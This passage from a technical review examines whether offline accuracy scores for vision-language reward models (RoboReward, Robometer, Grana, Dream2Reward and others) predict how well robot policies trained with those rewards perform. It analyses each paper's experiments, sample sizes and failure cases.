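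The overall score depends heavily on the mix of test videos. RoboReward also reports results for a 4B model retrained without the artificial failures. Its overall MAE rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its MAE on RoboArena, where the failures come from real policies, barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. The two models have the same size and architecture but very different overall errors, so training a policy with each would have been a good test of the benchmark, but RoboReward does not report one.

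### Two tasks on a WidowX arm

The real-robot test used two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer, both new to the reward models. The base policy was again a diffusion policy, trained on demonstrations from the same kind of arm. DSRL ran for 6,000 steps per task to improve this policy, with one reward at the end of each attempt of up to 70 steps.

The team compared three sources of reward. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 each gave a score from 1 to 5. The success rates come from 20 trials per task.

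| Reward used in training | Overall benchmark MAE | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on the monkey task and 70 on the drawer task, compared with 70 and 80 for human rewards. This is good evidence that a learned reward can improve a real robot's performance without anyone labelling its attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model with the lower benchmark error produced the better policy on both tasks.

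The test is weak evidence that the benchmark can rank rewards, because it includes only two learned rewards, too few to rule out chance. The second task adds less evidence than it seems to because it compares the same two models. Counting the human as a third reward with no error makes the ranking a little harder to get by chance, but few people would have expected a model to beat the human. The paper also reports only one result for each reward and task, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would differ. Each success rate has a wide margin of error because it is based on 20 trials.

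On the Bridge subset, GPT-5 mini's error is 0.530, well below RoboReward's 0.770, and Gemini 3 Pro's is also slightly lower than RoboReward's. The team could have tested whether this advantage carries over to training. GPT-5 mini should have trained a better policy than RoboReward did if error on similar recordings predicts training results, or a similar one if the overall score is the better guide. Adding Qwen3-VL 8B, from which the team trained RoboReward, would have shown how much of the gain came from the new training.

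MAE also predicted the size of the improvement poorly. The paper calls Gemini's effect on the drawer task minimal, but success there rose from 10% to 45%. On the monkey task, Gemini raised success by 5 percentage points, which is one extra success in 20 trials.

### Three wrong scores

An appendix to the paper gives three examples of Gemini scoring the robot's attempts wrongly. In the first, the gripper slid off to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer and Gemini gave it a 2. In the third, the robot held the monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down, and Gemini gave it a 5.

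The team then asked Gemini to describe each video in detail. It named the objects correctly, including the label on a can in the background, but made mistakes about the events that decided the outcome. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and a pull that never happened. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp. For the monkey, it added a placement that the video does not clearly show. Lee and colleagues suggest that, at least with the closed drawer, the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

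MAE weighs these mistakes by their size. Under the benchmark's rules, the closed drawer should score 1 and the open drawer 5, so the errors are 4 and 3. The hovering monkey should probably score 3 or 4, so its error is the smallest. But it could be the most harmful in training, because a policy that already earns full marks for holding the toy over the towel gets no extra reward for letting go. The paper does not report whether Gemini's policy learned to keep holding the toy. It says that RoboReward also makes this kind of mistake, and that such mistakes help explain why human rewards still trained better policies.

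### Later tests of RoboReward and of MAE

RoboReward did less well in another team's test. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) compared several rewards on four tasks in MetaWorld, a simulator with a robot arm at a table. Policies trained with RoboReward 8B did not reach a meaningful success rate. Policies trained with an ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted to answer 1 for success and 0 for failure, solved some of the tasks some of the time. Qwen's binary reward therefore did better than RoboReward's progress reward, the reverse of the two models' ranking on the benchmark.

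The comparison is imperfect because RoboReward was trained mostly on videos of real robots and may have been less accurate on simulated images. The prompts also differed, so the benchmark's figure for Qwen3-VL does not apply to the detector that Gumbsch and colleagues used. Even so, a developer who relied on the benchmark to choose a reward for MetaWorld would have chosen badly.

The same paper includes a more direct test of whether average error is the right thing to measure. The team used a few demonstrations to rewrite the detector's instruction, mainly to remove false positives, and left the model unchanged. On Can, one of the Robomimic tasks that Lee and colleagues also used, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% of failures to none, but it also cut the share of successes recognised from 100% to 68.8%. On Square, false positives fell from 1.4% to none and recognised successes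 from 33.3% to 6.7%. Policies trained with the new instructions did better on both tasks.

On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, these changes would have raised the MAE from 0.13 to 0.16 on Can and from 0.34 to 0.47 on Square. The rewards that trained the worse policies would therefore have scored better, though enough failures in the test set would reverse the order. The rates are rough because they come from the same three demonstrations per task that the team used to choose the instructions, but they show how a symmetric error score can penalise a change that helps training.

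Wu and colleagues also improved their base policy with a reward that looks poor by MAE. Their progress reward had an MAE of 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured on held-out frames labelled by their position in the video. If those frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames were, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have had a lower MAE, 0.273, even though a policy cannot learn anything from a constant reward.

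## Robometer: ordering frames and ordering attempts

Lee and colleagues judged rewards by the size of their errors. VOC and Kendall's tau instead measure whether a reward puts things in the right order. VOC compares frames within one successful video, while Kendall's tau compares whole attempts at a task. A reward can do well on one and badly on the other, so it matters which one predicts how well the trained policy performs.

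Liang and colleagues presented Robometer at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. They report both scores for several versions of their model, and they trained policies on some of these versions and on a competing reward.

### Learning from labels and from comparisons

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and learns from more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. For successful demonstrations, it learns to predict t/T, the share of the video that has elapsed. That label doesn't make sense for failed attempts, because when a robot lifts a cup, drops it and reaches for it again, the frames have no obvious progress values. Paying people to supply those values is expensive.

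Most failed attempts therefore enter the training only through comparisons. The model sees two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. If q is its probability for the first video, the loss is

L = −log q if the first video is better, and −log(1 − q) if the second is.

Training adds this loss to the loss for progress and to a third one for detecting success. The pairs come from three sources:

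- a successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

Only the first source needs recordings of failures. The other two turn successful demonstrations into artificial bad examples. Liang and colleagues removed each kind of pair in turn, and removing the rewound videos lowered the scores most. On recordings of real robots in new scenes, tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48 and VOC from 0.94 to 0.86.

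When Robometer serves as a reward, it takes a single video and outputs progress and a probability of success. Its comparison output is not used. Training on comparisons can therefore help only by changing the network that produces all three outputs. A more common method gives each video its own score and trains on the difference between the two scores. When the team tried that, tau was only 0.33.

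### Three versions tested on LIBERO-90

To see what the comparisons add, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model on a small dataset from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The first version learned only from progress labels on 1,709 successful demonstrations. The second used the same demonstrations and added comparisons. The full version also used 1,929 failed attempts, which the team made by replaying demonstrations with random noise in the robot's actions. The team tested all three on successes and failures from LIBERO-90, whose tasks none of the versions had trained on.

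| Version | VOC | Kendall's tau | Mean final score, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Adding comparisons made the model worse at ordering frames and better at ordering attempts. If no two attempts tie, a tau of 0.63 means the reward orders 82% of pairs correctly, and 0.74 means 87%. The full version reaches 96%, but this may overstate its accuracy because the test failures came from the same kind of noise as the training failures. A policy trained from scratch fails in other ways, for example by never reaching the object.

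The last column shows a problem that VOC does not measure. The progress-only version orders the frames of successful videos almost perfectly, but its final reward is on average only 0.11 higher for a success than for a failure. A policy trained on it would therefore get little extra reward for finishing the task.

The same contrast appears when the versions learn from Robometer's much larger training collection and score recordings of real robots. From the progress-only version to the full one, tau doubled from 0.31 to 0.64, while VOC barely moved, from 0.93 to 0.94. (The average hides one exception. On recordings from a two-armed Trossen robot, the progress-only version had a VOC of 0.20.)

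The two scores diverge even more in an experiment with RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections. Liang and colleagues trained an ordinary Qwen3-VL on this collection and compared it with a Robometer trained without it. Qwen3-VL had the higher VOC, 0.73 against 0.65, but a much lower tau, 0.10 against 0.44. A developer who looked only at VOC would have chosen Qwen3-VL, even though its average final scores for successes and failures differed by less than 0.01.

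These results show that VOC and tau measure different abilities. They don't show whether either ability matters for training, because the team trained no policies with the RoboFAC models.

### The learning curves

The team did train policies on the LIBERO versions, for two LIBERO-90 tasks: closing the top drawer of a cabinet and closing a microwave. The policies started from random weights and learned with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The team did five training runs per reward, each with a different random seed, and measured success over 25 attempts every 5,000 steps.

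On both tasks, policies trained with the full version learned faster than those trained with either of the others. They also needed only a quarter to a half as many steps as policies rewarded only for success. Liang and colleagues conclude that improvements in the offline scores consistently carry over to policy success.

This conclusion can't hold for both scores, because VOC ranks the progress-only version above the version with comparisons, and tau ranks them the other way round. At most one ranking can match how fast the two versions trained policies. Liang and colleagues plot the curves but do not say in the text or the appendix which of the two was faster. They do report that the full version came first, which agrees with both scores.

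So the experiment does not show that tau predicts how well training goes better than VOC does, though there is an indirect argument for tau. The full version leads the progress-only version by 0.02 in VOC, which seems too small to explain a clear difference in learning speed, but by 0.29 in tau. However, the full version was also trained on about twice as many recordings, and the extra data may have improved the reward in ways that neither score measures.

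The team chose these two tasks because a reward for success alone eventually brings the policy close to 100% success, which lets them compare learning speed. The curves therefore provide little evidence about tasks where a bad reward would stop a policy from ever succeeding. Both tasks also consist of pushing something shut, so they do not test whether the reward detects a slipped grasp or a misplaced object, where ordering attempts should help most. And with only three rewards to compare, a score unrelated to policy performance would still have picked the best one a third of the time.

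### Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot

In the robot experiments, Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B, which they considered the strongest competitor in their offline tests. The base policy was π0, a general-purpose model that maps images and instructions to robot actions. It controlled a Franka arm on a cluttered table. Like Lee and colleagues, they used DSRL, a training method that steers the base policy without changing its weights. Training took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

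In one task the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The other task had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. The offline scores in the table come from recordings the team made with robots and people at three universities, and neither reward was trained on them.

| | Base policy | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | – | 0.88 | 0.94 |
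| Kendall's tau | – | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Bowl on table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

On both tasks, the reward with the better offline scores trained the policy with the higher success rate. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 8% of the time on the bowl task and about 0.4% of the time on the two-stage task. These percentages don't account for differences between training runs, because the table has only one trained policy per reward and task.

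The comparison is limited as evidence about offline scores because it includes only two learned rewards, as did Lee and colleagues' robot test. Robometer scores higher on both VOC and tau, so we can't tell from its success which metric matters.

The size of Robometer's lead also depends partly on the output format, because RoboReward gives only whole scores from 1 to 5. Even if those scores rose in five equal steps during a video, their correlation with time would be 0.98 instead of 1. More importantly, two attempts of different quality can both get a 5, and such a tie lowers tau-a even though the reward hasn't put the pair in the wrong order. RoboReward was also designed to score an attempt once, at the end, but this experiment used it throughout.

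A third score, error size, ranks some rewards differently from tau. On the RoboReward benchmark, RoboReward 8B has a lower error than the 4B model (0.67 against 0.85) but a slightly worse tau (0.47 against 0.50). Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data has a higher error than RoboReward 8B (0.75) but a better tau (0.55). Liang and colleagues attribute the benchmark results of larger models to the five-level labels and to scoring only the end of each video. Training policies on these three rewards would have directly tested whether error or tau better predicts policy performance, but the robot experiments included only RoboReward 4B and the full Robometer.

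### Top scores for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues traced RoboReward's weaker result on the bowl task to its often giving 5 out of 5 when the robot picked up something other than the bowl. In this experiment, the reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success. The criterion was a score of 5 for RoboReward and a success probability above 0.6 for Robometer.

During training, RoboReward labeled 51 attempts as successes, of which 6 were real (12% precision). Robometer labeled 18, and all were real (100% precision). These figures describe the signal each policy received, but they are not a controlled comparison of the detectors, because each policy produced its own attempts and the two rewards therefore scored different ones.

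The reward design gave the policy an especially strong incentive to trigger false successes. At every step before the model flagged success, the robot received −1 plus the model's score (rescaled to between 0 and 1). When the model flagged success, the −1 was dropped and the attempt ended. Suppose the rescaled score stays at 0.4 until then, so that each step adds −0.6. Ignoring the discount factor, a robot that grabs the wrong object and triggers a false success at step 60 ends with a total of about −34. One that correctly places the bowl at step 150 ends with about −88, so training should favor the earlier, false success.

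Even so, the policy trained on RoboReward improved from 20% to 55%. Liang and colleagues do not explain why it improved despite so many false successes. RoboReward's scores earlier in each attempt may have been informative even when its final score was wrong.

On the two-stage task, RoboReward made a different mistake by accepting near misses. The base policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a complete success. The system then moved on to the lid, so the policy never had to correct the error. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

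VOC could not have revealed either problem, because it is computed only on successful videos with the correct instruction. Tau could in principle reveal the near misses, since it compares attempts of different quality at the same task, but it can reveal wrong-object errors only if the test recordings contain them.

Liang and colleagues did test offline whether Robometer's rewards depend on the instruction. They scored successful videos against their own instructions and those for other tasks, and Robometer gave a larger share of its total reward to the matching pairs than any competitor did. In another test, its comparison output chose the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time, but chose the better of two attempts at the same task only 82.5% of the time. But videos of different tasks are easier to tell apart because they usually differ in more than the object. On a drawer task,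 Luo and colleagues found that when the robot made the right movement on the wrong drawer, Robometer tended to score the failure above real successes.

### Frame order as the only reward

The evidence so far suggests that the ability to order frames is less useful than the ability to order attempts. The strongest evidence for frame ordering comes from *Rank-Then-Act*, in which Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) trained agents with frame order as their only reward.

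Their method begins with a vision-language model and videos of experts. As in Ma and colleagues' method, the model sees the frames of a clip in shuffled order. Only the first frame is in its proper place, and the model learns to number the others from earliest to latest. The team then freezes this scorer and uses it to train a policy. Every 15 steps, the scorer receives the agent's last 15 frames, shuffled in the same way, and the reward is

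r = ρ(predicted order, true order)

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, from −1 to 1. The calculation is that of VOC, but it has a different job. As an offline score, VOC rates a reward model on videos already known to be successful. Here it rates the agent's own behaviour, including its failures. If the agent makes the kind of progress that experts make, the scorer can recover the order of the frames and the reward is high. If the agent paces back and forth, the order is hard to recover and the reward is low. Frame order can in this way become a method of ordering attempts.

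Most of the experiments used two Game Boy games. In *Catrap*, a puzzle game, levels 4 and 6 have dead ends that force the player to backtrack. In *Kirby*, the agent had to reach the first boss. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame order, trained scorer | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Frame order, untrained scorer | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
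| CLIP similarity to the goal | 40% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| True reward for finishing | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

On the three Catrap levels, frame order trained better agents than the true reward did. The true reward is always correct, but an agent that rarely finishes a level rarely receives it. Frame order gives the agent feedback before it finishes. On *Kirby*, the true reward trained better agents, and frame order barely worked.

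Maksyuta and colleagues also trained scorers on other videos, so we can test whether VOC predicts success. They measured how well several scorers ordered the frames of expert videos of each level, and separately reported the success of agents trained with different scorers. If both sets of results come from the same scorers, as the descriptions suggest, the results compare as follows.

| Scorer's training videos | VOC on levels 2, 4, 6 | Agent success on levels 2, 4, 6 |
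|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09, 0.04, −0.07 | 47%, 0%, 4% |
| Other Game Boy games | 0.31, 0.43, 0.41 | 100%, 47%, 60% |
| All of Catrap | 0.35, 0.80, 0.72 | 100%, 47%, 60% |

Agents did poorly when their scorer's VOC was near zero and much better when it was moderate, but a higher VOC brought no visible further gain. On level 4, the Catrap scorer had almost twice the VOC of the scorer trained on other games, yet the agents' success rates were identical. Each trained scorer had only three training runs, and results varied widely between runs, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. Still, the pattern resembles the two-armed robot results of Ma and colleagues, where a very low VOC indicated poor performance but differences above that level meant little.

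Some of the scorers made serious errors. Maksyuta and colleagues show three examples from scorers on runs of 10 or so frames:

| Scorer | What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | paced back and forth | −0.04 |
| Undertrained | walked steadily into a dead end on level 3 | 0.66 |
| Undertrained | made clear progress in *Kirby* | 0.15 |

"Undertrained" here means that the scorer had learned from a different level. The dead end scored nearly as high as the 0.77 that a well-trained scorer gave to a good run. A steady walk in the wrong direction also has a clear order, and the correlation doesn't measure where the walk leads. In *Kirby*, the moving background apparently confused the scorer.

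Window length matters for a similar reason. The team edited expert videos to run forwards and backwards in a cycle, with no overall progress. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising throughout the cycle because the scorer detected some local order in each short piece. With windows of a few seconds, the total levelled off or fell. A policy rewarded over very short windows might therefore learn to repeat a movement that looks like progress. In *Catrap* level 2, shortening the window from 15 frames to 5 lowered success from 100% to 73%.

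The same limit appeared in robot tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, where the scorer sometimes gave high rewards to failed attempts in which the robot moved plausibly. When each was used alone, the frame-order reward did better there than Rank2Reward, an earlier method that also learns from the order of video frames. Both did worse than methods that added a classifier trained to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The classifier adds a comparison between attempts, which frame order lacks.

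## Rewards used to label or select recorded data

In most of the robot experiments so far, the policy made new attempts during training, so it could find and repeat any mistake that the reward overrated. Robotics teams also use rewards to score existing recordings. They drop or give less weight to the poor parts, then train the policy on what remains. The policy may still copy a failure that the reward wrongly accepts, but it can't earn more reward by producing more such failures.

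Offline scores might therefore be better forecasts in this setting. Researchers compute them on recordings, and here the reward mostly has to judge recordings.

### From progress to training weights

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Each action has a loss ℓₜ, which is large if the policy would have done something else. A reward can supply a weight wₜ for each action:

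L = Σ wₜℓₜ / Σ wₜ

Giving every action a weight of 1 is plain cloning. Filtering gives a weight of 1 to all actions in accepted rollouts and 0 to the rest. A progress reward allows finer choices because an action's weight can depend on how much predicted progress P changes during it, ΔP = P(after) − P(before).

Ma and colleagues use w = exp(τΔP), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Chen and colleagues apply the same formula to their log-probability score and cap the weight at 2. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to give each change a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0.

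Suppose a robot lifts a cup, pauses, drops it and lifts it again, and the reward model gives progress values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. With τ = 5 and thresholds at ±0.05, both chosen for illustration, the weights are:

| Step | ΔP | exp(5ΔP) | Capped at 2 | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lifts the cup | +0.1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1 |
| pauses | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| drops the cup | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
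| lifts it again | +0.3 | 4.48 | 2.00 | 1 |

Offline reinforcement learning uses the same changes as rewards. In Grana's version, the reward for a chunk of H actions is

r = Σ γʲ [P(sₜ₊ⱼ₊₁) − P(sₜ₊ⱼ)], for j = 0 to H − 1

With H = 20 and γ = 0.997, a steady rise from 0.40 to 0.50 gives a reward of about 0.097. The IQL algorithm then estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking chunk a in state s, and V(s), the value of state s. The advantage is A = Q − V, and training makes chunks with a high advantage more likely. Unlike a simple weight, the advantage can credit an action that helps only later, such as moving the gripper back to get a better grasp.

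These rewards resemble the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, but they are not added to a true reward. Ignoring discounting, they sum to the final predicted progress minus the initial predicted progress, so a failed rollout that ends with high predicted progress counts as good.

Only changes in predicted progress matter here, so adding 0.2 to every prediction would make almost no difference. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that filtering and retrieval mainly test comparative judgement, so success at them is not evidence that progress values are accurate in absolute terms.

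### Weighted and filtered imitation

Ma and colleagues (2024) base their claim that VOC predicts policy learning partly on weighted cloning of seven two-armed tasks. The correlation between VOC and the change in successes is 0.82 across all seven tasks, but −0.05 across the five with a VOC above 0.4. The overall correlation therefore depends on the two tasks with low VOC, opening a drawer and removing gears. Ma and colleagues attribute the low VOC to the overhead camera, which did not show enough detail to judge progress on either task.

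A low VOC can therefore result from poor video as well as from a poor reward. *OpenGVL* (2025), a benchmark built on the same method, treats a high VOC as necessary but not sufficient for good data.

Ma and colleagues tested filtering in simulation. For each of six two-armed tasks, they recorded 1,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded about half the time. Their detector accepted rollouts with a VOC above 0.5, because the model usually cannot recover the frame order of a failed attempt. They compared it with SuccessVQA, which asks a vision-language model whether the robot succeeded. The VOC detector had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.71, while SuccessVQA had a similar recall (0.73) but a precision of only 0.33. Imitating only the rollouts that the VOC detector accepted worked better than imitating all of them. Filtering with SuccessVQA often worked worse than not filtering, probably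 because it accepted so many failures.

Once a success detector is accurate, making it more accurate may improve the policy little. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained a model, SuccessVQA, to detect success instead of just prompting one. They used SuccessVQA and a detector built specifically for the task to separately filter human demonstrations of a robot inserting a large gear. The task-specific detector was 99.1% accurate and SuccessVQA was 95.0% accurate, so the task-specific detector made about a fifth as many errors. The resulting policies succeeded in 33% of 100 attempts with the task-specific detector and 30% with SuccessVQA, a difference that could easily be chance.

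TOPReward's policy experiment shows that weighting the training data can improve a policy, but not that a reward with a better offline score improves it more. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations, some of them clumsy, for each of six tasks on a small robot arm, and fine-tuned the same policy with and without weights. Weighting raised the total score, which includes partial credit for finished subtasks, from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, and every task improved. TOPReward's VOC on the team's own benchmark was 0.94, against 0.86 for Robometer, but the team did not train a policy with Robometer's weights.

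The two sizes of model behind TOPReward would also have made a good test because, on that benchmark, the smaller one is better at ordering frames (VOC 0.94 against 0.86), while the larger one is better at telling success from failure (AUROC 0.965 against 0.939). In a similar experiment with real rollouts, Wu and colleagues found that weights from an untrained Qwen3-VL had mixed effects but gave the best result on one of four tasks.

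### Grana: four rewards on the same rollouts

Grana's policy tests keep almost everything fixed except the reward. The model receives a written list of K subtasks, picks the one the robot is working on, and estimates the share p of it that is done. If k earlier subtasks are complete, total progress is

P = (k + p)/K

When the robot has finished six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh, P is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it then drops the screw it was inserting, it loses the half credit for the seventh subtask but keeps credit for the first six, so P falls to 6/9, or 0.67.

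Cao and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight. On 50 tasks that the models were not trained on, Grana had an RMSE of 0.180, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the best competing model. The team then used four reward models to score recorded rollouts of two new tasks, and ran the same offline reinforcement learning on each model's scores.

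| Task | Recorded rollouts | Trials per policy | Success with Grana | Success with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a star | 50 | 20 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Moving tubes from box to rack | 45 | 12 | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Across the four rewards, lower error on the 50 tasks went with higher or tied policy success on both tasks. This is stronger evidence than the two-reward comparisons of Lee and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues. Four rewards can be ranked in 24 ways, so without ties a random score would match the ranking on one task one time in 24. Each tied pair doubles that chance. The second task again adds less evidence, since the rewards are the same.

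Grana leads by three successes on each task, a small gap for so few trials. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time on the first task and 40% of the time on the second. Cao and colleagues conclude only that RMSE can help researchers decide which rewards to try first in policy training.

They also tested weighted cloning on two longer tasks, assembling a model airplane and a model car. The comparison included SARM2, which had the lowest average error of the competing methods on these tasks. The errors below are measured in subtasks, and each success rate comes from 12 trials.

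| Weights from | Error, airplane | Error, car | Success, airplane | Success, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% | 42% |
| SARM2 | 0.461 | 0.472 | 33% | 42% |
| Grana | 0.262 | 0.319 | 58% | 58% |

The reward with the lower error (RMSE) again led to the better policy. But training with SARM2's weights worked no better than plain cloning, even though SARM2's error was only about half a subtask in a task of nine or ten subtasks. RMSE did not indicate how accurate a reward had to be for its weights to improve on plain cloning.

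In a second round, all 12 new rollouts succeeded, so the weights could only separate more useful from less useful actions within them. Success rates were still higher with Grana's weights than without them (75% versus 50% on the airplane and 67% versus 42% on the car). Over both rounds, the weighted policies succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and the unweighted ones in 21.

It is surprising that the weights work, given how large Grana's error is. Cao and colleagues compute ΔP between frames a thirtieth of a second apart and give a human action full weight if progress rises by more than 0.0035 of a subtask. Grana's error on the airplane is 0.262 of a subtask, about 75 times that threshold. If the errors varied randomly from frame to frame, the weights would be noise. They can be useful only because neighbouring frames share most of their error, which cancels out in ΔP. RMSE does not measure how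 much error the frames share.

### Dream2Reward and the human demonstrations

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score movements instead of progress. From the recent images and the instruction, their model predicts how the image features would change over the next half second if the task were going well. If v is this predicted change and u the actual one, the core of the reward is

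r = cos(u, v) · exp(−|log(‖u‖/‖v‖)|)

The first factor is low if the scene changes in the wrong way, and the second if it changes too little or too much.

The team compared three rewards on four real-robot tasks. For each task, they had 50 human demonstrations and 50 rollouts from a policy trained on those demonstrations. They labelled the recordings with each reward, then used the labels to improve the policy through offline reinforcement learning. They calculated the AUROC on a set of 400 recordings with the same make-up and measured each success rate over 200 trials.

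| Reward | AUROC | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | – | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.41 | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 0.93 | 28% |
| Dream2Reward | 0.95 | 34.5% |

The rewards rank in the same order on offline accuracy and on policy performance. Dream2Reward clearly beat plain cloning, but its lead over Robometer is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time.

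The AUROC is also less informative than it looks, because all 166 failures came from the policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A score that gave every human demonstration the same high value and every policy rollout the same low value would rank the 200 demonstrations above every failure and tie the other 34 successes with the failures. Its AUROC would be (200 + 17)/234 = 0.93, the same as Robometer's. An AUROC computed on the policy's rollouts alone would show whether the rewards separate successes from failures.

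Robo-Dopamine's poor score depends on how the team used it, which was to judge each moment without the rest of the video. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it finished recordings with the last frame as a picture of the goal, and its progress curves agreed closely with human ones (tau-b of 0.79). This second use is possible with recorded data because the whole video is available before training begins. An offline score for one use may be weak evidence about the other.

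### VICTR: choosing which example to retrieve

VICTR uses a progress model to select recordings while the robot works. It stores ten demonstrations of each task, cut into short pieces. At each step, the progress model scores the robot's current view, and VICTR retrieves the piece with the closest score. The policy uses this piece as an example when choosing its next actions. Because the policy's parameters stay fixed, it can't learn to exploit the progress model, but the progress model must still score new behaviour.

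On eight unfamiliar tasks, the base policy succeeded 6.2% of the time without examples. Success was 15.0% when the system chose examples by visual similarity and 23.8% when it chose them by progress. (Elsewhere the paper gives 2.7% and 25.0% for the first and last of these.)

Macesanu and colleagues then tested four progress models with the same policy. Their own model, IC-VFE, takes a demonstration as input before it scores the robot's progress. RECAP estimates how much time is left until success. People marked milestones in the videos to make reference curves, and the table shows how closely each model's estimates matched those curves on unfamiliar tasks.

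| Progress model | Kendall's tau-b | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| RECAP | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| IC-VFE | 0.52 | 0.65 |

With IC-VFE, the policy completed 62.7% of the milestones on four unfamiliar tasks, compared with 29.2% for the best of the other models. IC-VFE also had the best agreement, but agreement did not predict the size of the gap. IC-VFE's tau-b is only 0.09 higher than RECAP's, yet its policy completed more than twice as many milestones. The difference in tau-b between RECAP and Robometer is larger, at 0.16, but neither model's policy completed more than 29.2%.

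The agreement scores also rank the two versions of Robometer in the wrong order. Fine-tuning raised Robometer's agreement with people on unfamiliar tasks, but the paper reports that it degraded out-of-domain performance. This must mean the policy's performance, because Robometer's agreement rose in every comparison the paper reports, so the mismatch seems real. It may not be large, because both versions agreed poorly with people and the policy test covered only half of the unfamiliar tasks used to measure agreement.

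The two results could also truly differ, because agreement compares frames within one video, while retrieval compares a frame from the robot's attempt with frames from other videos. Suppose a model's scores rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 in demonstrations but only from 0.1 to 0.5 in the robot's own attempts. The scores within each video are in perfect order, so tau-b is 1. But halfway through the task the robot's view scores 0.3, so the system retrieves a piece from a quarter of the way through a demonstration. Fine-tuning could improve the order within videos and still make scores less consistent between them, though the paper does not test this.

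A model that only tracks time can score well on agreement, as it can on VOC. Among models given whole recordings, TOPReward had the highest tau-b on unfamiliar tasks, 0.81, but Macesanu and colleagues found that its values rose steadily whatever the robot did. They used Robo-Dopamine to label their training data instead. Chen and colleagues had found that a wrong instruction sharply lowers TOPReward's score at the end of a video. Both findings can be true if the instruction affects the level of the values but not their upward slope.

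### Recorded data compared with live training

Robo-Dopamine is one of the few rewards tested both on recorded data and in online training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also used it to train policies from scratch on Liang and colleagues' two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, but the policies learned neither. On the microwave task, the 20% of checkpoints with the highest learned reward had a true success rate of only 0.5%. On recorded data, the same reward did no visible harm and may have helped a little. This supports part of the argument for recorded data, that a faulty reward does less damage when the policy cannot discover and exploit its faults by exploring. However, the tasks and starting policies also differed, so the setting may not be the only cause of the different results.

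Less damage also makes the results harder to predict, because the policies perform more similarly. In the real-robot test, the success rate of the policy from the best of the three rewards was only 12 percentage points away from that of the policy from a reward with a below-chance AUROC. Reliably detecting the 6.5-point gap between Robometer and Dream2Reward would have required about 800 trials per policy.

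A policy trained on recorded data can still take actions that the reward has not scored. In the Dream2Reward experiment, unlike in weighted cloning, the robot adjusts its actions in whatever direction the learned value function rates more highly. This can lead to actions that appear in no recording, for which nobody has checked the value function's estimates.

In Grana, Dream2Reward and VICTR, the reward with the best offline score also produced the best policy, but each time it was the reward the paper proposed. Researchers are less likely to publish a new reward that scores best offline but trains a worse policy, so these results are weak evidence that offline scores predict policy performance. The ranking of the other rewards is more informative. It was the same offline and in policy performance in Dream2Reward and, with possible ties, in Grana, but not for the two versions of Robometer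 in VICTR.

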